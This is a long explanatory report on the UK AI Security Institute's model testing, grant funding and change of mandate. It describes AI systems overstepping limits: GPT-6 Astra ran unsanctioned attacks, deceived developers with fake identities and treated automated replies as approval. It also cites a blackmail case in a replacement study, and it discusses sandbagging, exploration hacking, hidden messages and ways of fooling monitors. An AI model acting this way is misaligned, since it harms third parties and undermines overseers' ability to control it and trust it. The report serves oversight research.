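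In a cyber evaluation, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked it to, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

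AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the task explicitly to the listed local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. Asking for permission is useful if a person answers, but many companies use agents so that no one has to be available to do that.

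The 29.2% is not the chance that Astra will attack somebody when a person asks it to fix a spreadsheet. It is the rate for a model that already has a hacking task, has a tempting route outside its limits and works without its usual filters. A rough way to estimate the number of attacks in ordinary use is

attacks = N × s × p × (1 − b)

where N is the number of tasks that people give the model, s is the share of tasks that offer a similar temptation, p is the chance that the model attacks when tempted, and b is the share of attacks that safeguards block. AISI's test provides an estimate of p and none of the others.

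Suppose users set 10 million tasks, one in 10,000 resembles AISI's scenario, and safeguards block 99% of attacks. With p at 29.2%, the model would carry out about three attacks that the safeguards miss. Without safeguards, it would carry out about 292. All the inputs except p are invented, and changing them could raise or lower the result by a factor of a thousand. The example shows why a high rate in a test can go with very few incidents among the public, and why the same rate matters much more inside a company that runs hacking tests with the safeguards off.

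The estimate of p may itself be wrong because of Astra's awareness of the simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. Astra might attack less often if it believed its victims were real, but the experience with Mythos 5 is a reason not to assume this. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the rate itself, since all three faced the same kind of test. OpenAI says its own alignment tests show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model can break fewer rules on average and still be more likely to attempt one serious kind of attack. OpenAI's claim covers more situations, but the company was judging a product it was about to sell.

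AISI built the Astra test from past incidents. It acknowledged that a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model had shown, and called this "an urgent and open technical question".

### Do contrived tests exaggerate the danger?

Critics of this research argue that testers who search long enough will find a situation in which a model behaves badly, and that this situation may have little to do with how people use the model. A worrying action may also have an innocent explanation, such as conflicting instructions. AISI set out both criticisms in its April 2026 study of environmental factors.

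The argument began before AISI's own incident. In an Anthropic study, models about to be replaced could choose blackmail. Lynch, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had gradually closed off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best, but said the model could always have recognised the harm and accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger added that the researchers had said openly that this was a stress test and did not represent normal use.

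These replies justify the research but do not answer the worry about frequency. A crash test is useful even though few drivers hit a concrete wall, but it does not show how often accidents happen. The study of 12 features answers the second criticism better. It found that clearer instructions reduce bad behaviour, as the critics would expect, but that incentives also affect it, which is harder to explain as confusion.

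The tests could also understate misbehaviour, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test, and AISI found that models could pick out its sabotage scenarios. AISI's reports of no unprompted sabotage therefore deserve as much caution as its alarming results. Those reports also make it harder to accuse AISI of arranging its tests to produce a scandal.

The July incident weakens the objection most, because nobody had designed that test to tempt a model into deceiving strangers. But the incident involved a hacking task, disabled filters and sometimes a faulty prompt, and AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. In later evidence from outside AISI, Help Net Security reported that the Australian Prime Minister had confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

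These cases show that models sometimes attack real targets without anyone telling them to, but not how often this happens in everyday work. To find out, researchers would need to search large numbers of records from ordinary use, which only the developers and their customers hold. Anthropic has shown that a large search is feasible. It scanned records of its own tests for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million records flagged by the scan. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

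## What do the Alignment Project and the other grants pay for?

AISI's grants pay researchers outside government to look for ways to prevent the misbehaviour and misuse that its own staff test for. The largest programme, the Alignment Project, has awarded about £27 million to some 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. About a fifth of that money came from OpenAI. AISI promised a second round for summer 2026 but has since postponed it.

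### What a grant includes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for up to £1 million in cash and for a share of up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors would offer venture capital to companies hoping to sell alignment products. The smallest grants are £50,000, and AISI scientists advise the researchers.

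Projects must address one of two questions from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries, and how to build systems that don't try. Researchers often call work on the first question "control". In the July 2026 incident, better control would have cut the Mythos 5 agent off from the internet, while better alignment would have produced an agent that did not try to deceive a stranger.

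Universities and non-profits normally receive grants, while companies may have to give investors a share of their equity, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Researchers own what they develop, but the programme gets a free worldwide licence to use it. The funders usually pay monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects the funders from paying for work that isn't done, but it may be hard on small organisations that have to pay salaries first.

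### How AISI chose the projects

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each applicant first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and how to solve it. AISI shortlisted 101 for full applications and funded 60. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

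UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria, and a proposal has to meet all of them. Reviewers ask whether a project is relevant, feasible and innovative, whether its results would be of practical use, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. Applicants can ask for more money without being marked down if they can justify it.

AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who helped improve the proposal over three or four weeks. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions, because someone who has spent weeks on a proposal may want it to win. A selection board then made the funding decisions.

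This is a sensible precaution, but it came late in the process. The research sponsors also reviewed the expressions of interest, and about seven in eight applicants dropped out at that stage, some because they were ineligible. The independent panel saw only the remaining 101, and three in five of those got funding. AISI's staff therefore did most of the choosing. That is probably good for the quality of the research, since few people know the subject as well, but ideas that AISI's scientists found unpromising had little chance of reaching the panel.

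### Is £27 million the size of the fund or the sum awarded?

The £27 million seems to be both the amount available and the amount awarded. In February 2026 AISI and the government described £27 million as "available". By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that "over £27 million were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round. OpenAI's account of its own contribution fits this, because the company expected its money to fund more of the projects reviewers had already vetted "in the current round".

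The average award is about £450,000, or £27 million divided by 60 projects. The figure is approximate because AISI gives both numbers as "over" those amounts, and the total may include computing credits as well as cash. If it includes all £5 million of the AWS credits, the average cash grant is about £367,000. A few grants close to the £1 million limit would also raise the average above what a typical project received. Assuming a researcher costs £150,000 a year with overheads, £450,000 pays for three researchers for a year.

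In February, AISI said that applications for the second round would open that summer. By August, it was saying on its website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but the money had apparently run out, and the government was breaking up AISI's parent department at the time. The £120 million that the Treasury promised in October is partly for research, so it could pay for another round.

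### Whose money is it?

OpenAI's share is the clearest. It gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The grant is 21% of the total.

The other shares are mostly unknown. Microsoft pledged an undisclosed amount, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*. Anthropic has backed the programme from the start and provides computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Davidson (2025) reports in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that Canada's AI safety institute is giving up to $1 million through the research organisation CIFAR, but only for Canadian research. She does not say whether the amount is in Canadian or US dollars.

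| Backer | Type | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company | £5.6 million |
| AWS | Company | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Anthropic | Company | Computing resources, value not given |
| Microsoft | Company | Undisclosed |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | Not given |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Public | Up to $1 million |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Public | Not given |
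| AISI and two other British public funders | Public | Not given separately |

The programme's total funding rose by £12 million, to £27 million, between July 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI provided about £5.6 million of the increase, and other sources provided about £6.4 million. The published figures don't establish that British taxpayers paid for most of the programme, though they may well have. The figures show only that up to £21.4 million came from a mix of governments, charities and other companies, so it would be wrong to count the whole £27 million as British public spending on AI risk.

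### How the alignment team looks for problems

AISI's alignment team does its own research and looks for questions that other people could answer. AISI published the team's agenda in May 2025. It starts from the team's belief that no known technical method would reliably keep AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. The team also thinks that alignment researchers tend to pick problems that are elegant or easy to test, so other important problems get too little attention.

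The team addresses this by starting with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a very capable AI system, so the team takes a promising idea for alignment and sketches the argument a developer would need to make if the idea worked. The sketch has gaps where nobody has the proof or the data. The team tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computing a task requires. It can then fund specialists in that field who have never worked on alignment.

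AISI's first sketch concerns honesty. A deceptive system could hide almost any other fault, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm. One proposal for training honest systems is debate, in which AI systems argue about a question and a person judges. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend and the systems will therefore learn to tell the truth.

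A developer who used debate would have to defend four claims:

1. The system has learned to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the system plays it well.
3. The system will behave in a similar way after release.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

All four are doubtful. The first could fail because of "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reward and so never learns it. The fourth is a problem even if training works almost perfectly. Suppose a system answers a million questions and gets 1,000 wrong. If the mistakes are random, most will probably do little harm. But a system with harmful goals could give its wrong answers on the questions where they would do the most damage. AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer decides anything important, but it accepts that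 this is not a complete solution.

### A worked example: arguments too long to check

The second claim has a gap called the obfuscated arguments problem, which complexity theorists are well suited to study. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with ten smaller claims, supports each of those with ten more, and could continue this way for six levels, which would give a million claims at the bottom. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which.

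The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong and has to show where. At each level it picks one of the ten claims to challenge, and the debate moves down to the claims that support it. The dishonest debater has to state only 60 claims along the way, ten at each level. The honest one may have to examine a million to find the mistake, and if it guesses, its chance of ending up at the false claim is one in a million. In general, with k claims at each step and d levels, the dishonest debater states

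k × d claims

while the honest debater may have to search

k^d claims.

Adding a level makes the liar's job slightly longer and the honest debater's job k times as long. If the honest debater fails to find a mistake, the judge may conclude that there isn't one, and training would then reward the lie.

AISI's proposed fix is called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to choose an estimate to dispute. If one claim in ten is false and the estimator cannot tell which, it can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover cannot locate the mistake either, so it cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong. The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw.

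The repair creates a new gap. Suppose that an honest argument has 100 steps and that its conclusion needs every one of them. If each step is certain, so is the conclusion. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance, and the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

A judge would hardly notice an error of one percentage point per step, but it turns a certain conclusion into an unlikely one. AISI's method requires arguments to be "stable", meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the result, but many honest arguments are unstable.

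A theorist can now work on this question without knowing much about AI. Other fields have "threshold theorems", which show how to get a reliable computation from unreliable parts as long as the parts do not fail too often. The team wants to know whether similar theorems hold for arguments in ordinary language. It also wants experiments, because nobody knows how often obfuscated arguments would appear in debates between real AI systems.

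Tying so much research to debate is risky. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway, and a member of the team agreed that this was important. Exploration hacking, for example, could undermine any method that relies on training. The stability theorems seem to depend more on debate, and would probably lose much of their value if developers never used it.

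### What the funded projects study

The 60 projects cover much more than debate. The best known is by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should assess claims without pursuing aims of its own. The system also records where its information came from and how trustworthy the source is, which should help it separate facts from opinions.

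This is an attempt to build a different kind of AI, and it would reduce the risk of deception if it worked. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a readable conversation between the two parts would help only if that conversation determined what the system did. Companies also sell agents for their ability to act, so they may not want a system designed to avoid acting.

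Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect what people do. They and their colleagues are applying this work to AI systems. One of their subjects is "memory design", in which a developer decides what an AI system remembers, a control that employers don't have over workers. This could be useful to AISI because in July 2026 its agents found and used material that earlier agents had left behind.

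At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Training can produce many different models that do equally well on the training data, and developers find it hard to predict which one they will get. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose results follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it on larger models and examine whether developers can use it to steer training towards aligned models. Developers may well be able to predict the results better without being able to steer them.

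Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two other Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy is working on a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a project on what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Van Roy's subject is close to the worst outcomes that AISI worries about, while Duchi's work could also help a company that only wants its chatbot to flatter users less.

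AISI's project descriptions cover planned work, so it is too early to judge what the money has achieved. The programme recommends that projects last six months to two years, and those that started in early 2026 could run into 2028. Every team must submit a final report on its findings, which AISI will check against the agreed outcomes. Publishing these reports, including those on failed projects, would be an easy way to show what the public got for its money.

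### The two smaller programmes

AISI's first grants, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, had a different purpose. AISI announced them at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and they provided about £4 million for 20 projects. They concern the risks that arise when many organisations come to depend on AI, for example in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the aim was to make society more resilient to these risks. A badly designed AI system could harm a hospital even if the underlying model was perfectly aligned.

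The £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, a few weeks after AISI changed its name. Its grants range from £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so spending the full amount would support at least 25 projects. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* emphasised misuse and the protection of critical industries, but the fund also covers human oversight of AI systems. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, named alignment and oversight as two of the main open questions in the field.

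The three programmes total about £36 million, including the private money. Three quarters of this went to the Alignment Project, the programme most directly concerned with loss of control. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the smaller programmes to apply to the Alignment Project.

### Does company money threaten independence?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell AI systems and also help pay for research into whether such systems are safe. Critics may reasonably suspect that the companies will favour research that suits them. OpenAI denies having any influence on the selection process, and the timing mostly supports this. Full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant, and AISI had already published the priorities of the programme that received the money.

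But the rules leave more room for influence than OpenAI's statement suggests. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria", so a company could choose to support only the projects it liked. Funders can also set their own terms, and AISI decides on publication restrictions case by case, depending partly on where the money comes from. These restrictions are the more serious problem, because a company that could delay or prevent the publication of an unwelcome result would not need to influence which projects are selected. AISI could remove this worry by guaranteeing every grant holder the right to publish anything except dangerous information.

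The advisory board also has some awkward connections. Transformer pointed out that one member, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board. Bengio is also an adviser, and his own organisation received a grant. UK AISI says the advisers guide "the direction and research focus" of the programme, which is different from choosing which applicants get grants. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, but its guidance for applicants doesn't cover what an adviser with an interest has to do. The field is so small that AISI could hardly find experts with no connections to companies or applicants, so clear rules would be more useful than trying to find some.

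In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the investment but warned against depending on foreign technology companies that own the infrastructure. Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft, so Boost has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right that researchers who build their experiments around free AWS credits may find it hard to switch providers when the credits run out.

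AISI probably has more important ties to OpenAI than the company's £5.6 million. It needs OpenAI's permission to test the company's unreleased models. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also reported that the British government signed a wider agreement with OpenAI on security and infrastructure in the month the Alignment Project began. The government would therefore have had reasons to keep OpenAI happy even without the grant. Company money could become a bigger threat in later rounds if AISI came to rely on it and avoided projects that might embarrass a donor.

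There is also a good argument for taking the money. OpenAI says outside researchers should explore ideas that would still be useful if the methods now popular in AI companies stopped working. A company has little commercial reason to do much of this research itself, so the public benefits if the company pays for it without controlling the results.

### Are the sums too small?

In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn called £27 million a "rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development. He noted that OpenAI was close to a deal that would value it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution is less than 0.001% of that. A company can't spend its valuation, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI could afford to give far more.

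The Alignment Project looks much larger when compared with charitable funding for the same kind of research. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate, or three times as much, though the funded projects may spend it over two years. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, is spending more than twice as much as the Alignment Project on its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

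More money would help only if there are enough good researchers to fund. AISI left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded. At the average of £450,000 each, funding them all would have cost about £18 million. Some were presumably not good enough, but all 41 had been chosen over about 700 others. The alignment team estimated in 2025 that the known problems in alignment could occupy ten times as many theorists. Theory is fairly cheap because a mathematician mainly needs a salary and time, so a few million pounds can make a real difference.

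OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers often cannot run experiments that need frontier models and a lot of computing. A grant of £450,000 does not change that, and the programme's computing credits probably help more with small models than with the most capable ones. If alignment depends mainly on large experiments, AI companies will have to do most of the work, and grants of this size will have a limited effect.

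The gap after the first round may do more damage than the size of the grants. AISI wanted to bring economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists into a new field, but these researchers are less likely to hire students and give up other work for a single grant with no clear prospect of another.

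## Did the focus on catastrophic risk survive the change of name?

AISI kept its focus on catastrophic risk after ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and its work on loss of control grew. The clearest loss was a promise to study bias and discrimination, subjects that had barely featured in AISI's published work. It is harder to judge what happened to the work on biological weapons, because AISI keeps most of it secret.

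### What the minister announced

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its scientists were studying the most serious new risks, and named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the possibility that AI could undermine human control. He also said they were "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

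Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" early in the speech, but later said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", particularly if it were artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of danger from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

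The UK government's announcement that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's subjects, but did not mention loss of control. A journalist relying on it could easily have concluded that ministers had dropped that risk. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave the same four examples in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, but added the warning about the models themselves.

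The main practical change was a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also announced that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess frontier models' abilities in dual-use science. AISI would also build on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The UK government had already promised in 2023 that the institute would draw on defence and national security specialists.

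Kyle told AISI to test models from every country, whether open or closed. He said the government could not discuss the results in public but would share them with allies. AISI has since disclosed more than that, and published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* noted that Kyle spoke three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a new international agreement on AI. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* described a "degree of controversy" over signs that the government was paying less attention to AI safety. The government's press release on the renaming also announced an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, whose products the institute tests.

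### How people read the change

Some observers saw the change of name as a retreat. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* argued that "safety" covered more than "security", including misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. It also repeated TechCrunch's observation that a government plan for AI, published the month before, never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* made a similar judgement in its headline.

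AI Now, an American research institute that is critical of large AI companies, worried instead that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the systems' own weaknesses could create new threats. This is a reasonable concern about the armed forces, but the partnership Kyle described was for assessing dangerous abilities, not for choosing military software. Nothing AISI has published since then suggests that it has begun advising the defence ministry on what to buy, though this is only weak reassurance because AISI could not publish much about such work.

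Defenders of the change said it made the mandate clearer. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in the UK government announcement that the institute had focused on security "from the start". In a video report by Brooksl, Kyle told a television reporter that he was changing the name "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Both men had an obvious interest in presenting the change as harmless, but their claim about AISI's work was factual, and its publications can help test it.

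The change may also have been meant to please Washington, though the evidence is circumstantial. Britain had just sided with the United States in Paris, as UKAuthority reported, and Kyle explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech, subjects on which the Trump administration distrusted government involvement. Four months later, Howard Lutnick dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name while complaining about censorship. But Kyle also spent part of his speech on loss of control, which Lutnick's officials later left off their list of demonstrable risks. If Kyle wanted to please Washington, he seems to have done it by giving up the subjects that mattered least to AISI's scientists.

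Part of the disagreement comes from the word "security", which has more than one meaning. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. These harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. The government defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from people who might damage, disrupt or steal from them. Under those definitions, an AI Security Institute would mostly protect AI systems from attack and theft.

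Kyle was using "security" in its ordinary political sense of protecting the country and its people from serious threats, whether these came from a hostile state, a fraudster or an AI system that nobody could control. That meaning includes loss of control. It doesn't include a chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men, which would clearly count as a harm under the 2023 definition of safety. The new name therefore excluded some ordinary harms but still covered the worst ones.

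### What happened to the mandate

AISI published a research agenda on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the speech. It had chosen six areas of risk, mainly for their potential to "cause severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security. These six match the four areas in the 2023 paper fairly closely.

| Area in the 2023 founding paper | Nearest equivalent in the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
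| Help for malicious actors, such as cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and disinformation | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse; human influence |
| Harm to society, such as manipulation, loss of trust, bias and discrimination | Human influence; societal resilience; no area for bias or discrimination |
| How well safeguards withstand attack | A separate programme on safeguards |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, with further work on control and alignment |

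The language about loss of control became stronger. The founding paper said there "may be a risk" that human overseers could no longer constrain a system. In 2025, AISI wrote that models "may increasingly be able to autonomously cause catastrophic harms". It asked its Autonomous Systems team to find out whether control and alignment were good enough for models' abilities, and to look for any tendency in models to cause catastrophic harm directly or to try to escape human control permanently. If AISI had been retreating from catastrophic risk, it would probably have softened this language or left it out.

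The planned methods were also specific enough to suggest that AISI meant it. The team was borrowing techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis. This starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose that a model could steal its own weights only by getting past both a company's network controls and its monitoring. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 10,000:

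0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a model skilled enough to defeat the network controls may also be skilled enough to fool the monitor. If the two always failed together, the theft would succeed once in 100 attempts. A second safeguard may therefore add much less protection against a capable model than against random equipment faults. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why the team wanted to study which future abilities would make existing controls useless.

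AISI planned tests for several such abilities, including sandbagging. The agenda said a model might sandbag by misbehaving so rarely that a short test would miss it, waiting until a date when testing was likely to be over, or recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. AISI also wanted to know whether models could pass hidden messages to each other, and whether they could sabotage the research that companies use to make later models safe. It has since published work on sandbagging and sabotage.

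The agenda also kept much of the 2023 focus on society. AISI described its work on societal resilience as new for 2025. This work covers slower or less dramatic dangers, such as overreliance on AI, market instability caused by interacting AI agents, and economic disruption from changes in the labour market. AISI's human influence team was studying emotional attachment to chatbots as well as political persuasion. TechRadar's prediction of a turn towards cybersecurity at the expense of society was therefore mostly wrong about the mandate.

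AISI connects some of this softer work to loss of control. In one planned study, people and chatbots will play a game in which a detective talks to another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. An AI system might have to deceive its overseers to get around them, and AISI regards the behaviours tested in the game as a "critical link" on the path to loss of control. The connection is plausible, but the game is weak evidence of how well a model could deceive a suspicious engineer.

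### Staff, money and a new home in government

AISI's funding stayed broadly stable after the renaming, although ministers planned a small cut. In 2023 the Conservative government had promised to keep annual funding at its existing level for the rest of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money. The Labour government has broadly kept that promise, and later promised more funding.

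The best evidence that AISI kept its focus on catastrophic risk is its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, which it launched five months after the renaming. A stable budget alone wouldn't show this, because AISI could have kept all its money and spent it on studying fraud. The criminal misuse team appears to have been an addition, since AISI continued to recruit and pay for work on control and alignment alongside it.

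AISI's place in government has changed more than its budget. In July 2026, ministers broke up the technology department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to lead the government's overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth", according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

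In September the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to that taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI can now warn the Prime Minister more directly, but its staff may find it harder to report unwelcome findings when their close colleagues are responsible for growth.

The move could also lead some of AISI's staff to leave. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of the department "a big mistake". AISI is particularly likely to lose people because they could earn much more at the companies whose models they test.

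The institute's official purpose is as broad as it was under the old name. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no special mention of crime or defence. The institute's own home page still describes its goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

### What AISI published before and after

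AISI's blog is the most complete public record of its work. As of 17 November 2026, it listed 97 posts, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after it.

| AISI's category | February 2024 to 13 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 to 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 17 | 18 |
| Red Team | 1 | 12 |
| Engineering | 0 | 6 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 4 |
| Control | 0 | 4 |
| Safety Cases | 3 | 0 |
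| Chem-Bio | 0 | 2 |
| Model Transparency | 0 | 1 |
| Analysis | 0 | 1 |
| No category shown | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The list gives no category or date for 27 of the posts. These have their own row in the table, and their position between dated posts in the list determines their period. None is close enough to the renaming for its period to be in doubt.

In its first year of blogging, AISI put two thirds of its posts in the "Organisation" category, which covers news about the institute itself, such as partnerships, progress reports and grants, but also some test results. After the renaming, that share fell to a quarter. Posts outside the category rose from roughly 0.7 a month over the first 12 months or so to 2.6 a month over the 21 months after the renaming. Some of this increase came from a new organisation finishing its first projects, so it should not be credited to the change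 of name.

The categories don't reliably show what a post is about. For example, AISI filed its investigation of why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project under "Organisation", and gave its incident report no category. Judging by titles and summaries instead, at least 17 of the 72 later posts are about models that misbehave, escape, copy themselves or evade oversight, or about ways to prevent this. Only one or two of the 25 earlier posts are, the clearest being one from August 2024 on safety cases for loss of control. The exact numbers depend on which posts one counts as being about these topics, but no sensible way of counting would reverse the trend.

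AISI has published three or four posts on crime since it was renamed: one on AI and future crimes, one on child sexual abuse material, one on fraud and cybercrime, and a fourth, depending on whether it counts, on a partnership with the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Ministers gave crime more prominence than any other change they announced in February 2025, but AISI has published several times as much about AI systems that act against people's wishes.

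The blog also supports part of Kyle's claim that he was describing what AISI already did. None of the 25 early posts mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. If bias had been a major part of the institute's work in its first 15 months, at least one title would probably have mentioned it. However, a post may cover a subject without mentioning it in the summary, and AISI may have done work it never wrote about.

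AISI's work in the months just after the speech is perhaps the most telling evidence, because few politicians were then asking about loss of control and AISI could have quietly dropped the subject. In March 2025 it described its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". In April it published a paper on testing control measures for AI agents and its benchmark for self-replication. The agenda followed in May and the Alignment Project in July. Staff must have started much of this work before February, so the spring papers could reflect the institute's earlier priorities. But the Alignment Project was a new commitment, and AISI kept adding to this research for the next year and a half.

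### What AISI chose to test and disclose in 2026

AISI was still studying dangers from AI systems themselves in 2026, which suggests that it had not become mainly a crime and cyber laboratory. In April it published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, a danger that involves no human criminal. In May it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. In July its staff described their attacks on AI companies' internal monitors, and at the end of September they reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

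AISI also disclosed the July incident involving its own agents and spent months investigating the cause. Some disclosure was unavoidable, because GitHub and the affected people already knew. But AISI published evidence that made the model's behaviour look worse, when it could have presented the episode as a technical fault. One would hope for this from an institute that takes misbehaving models seriously.

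The most direct evidence is a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026 and signed by AISI's directors (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*), though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will work for much more capable systems.

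Much of the directors' concern was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. Part of the danger is speed. If people need six months to test and understand a model but its successor arrives after three, they fall further behind with every generation.

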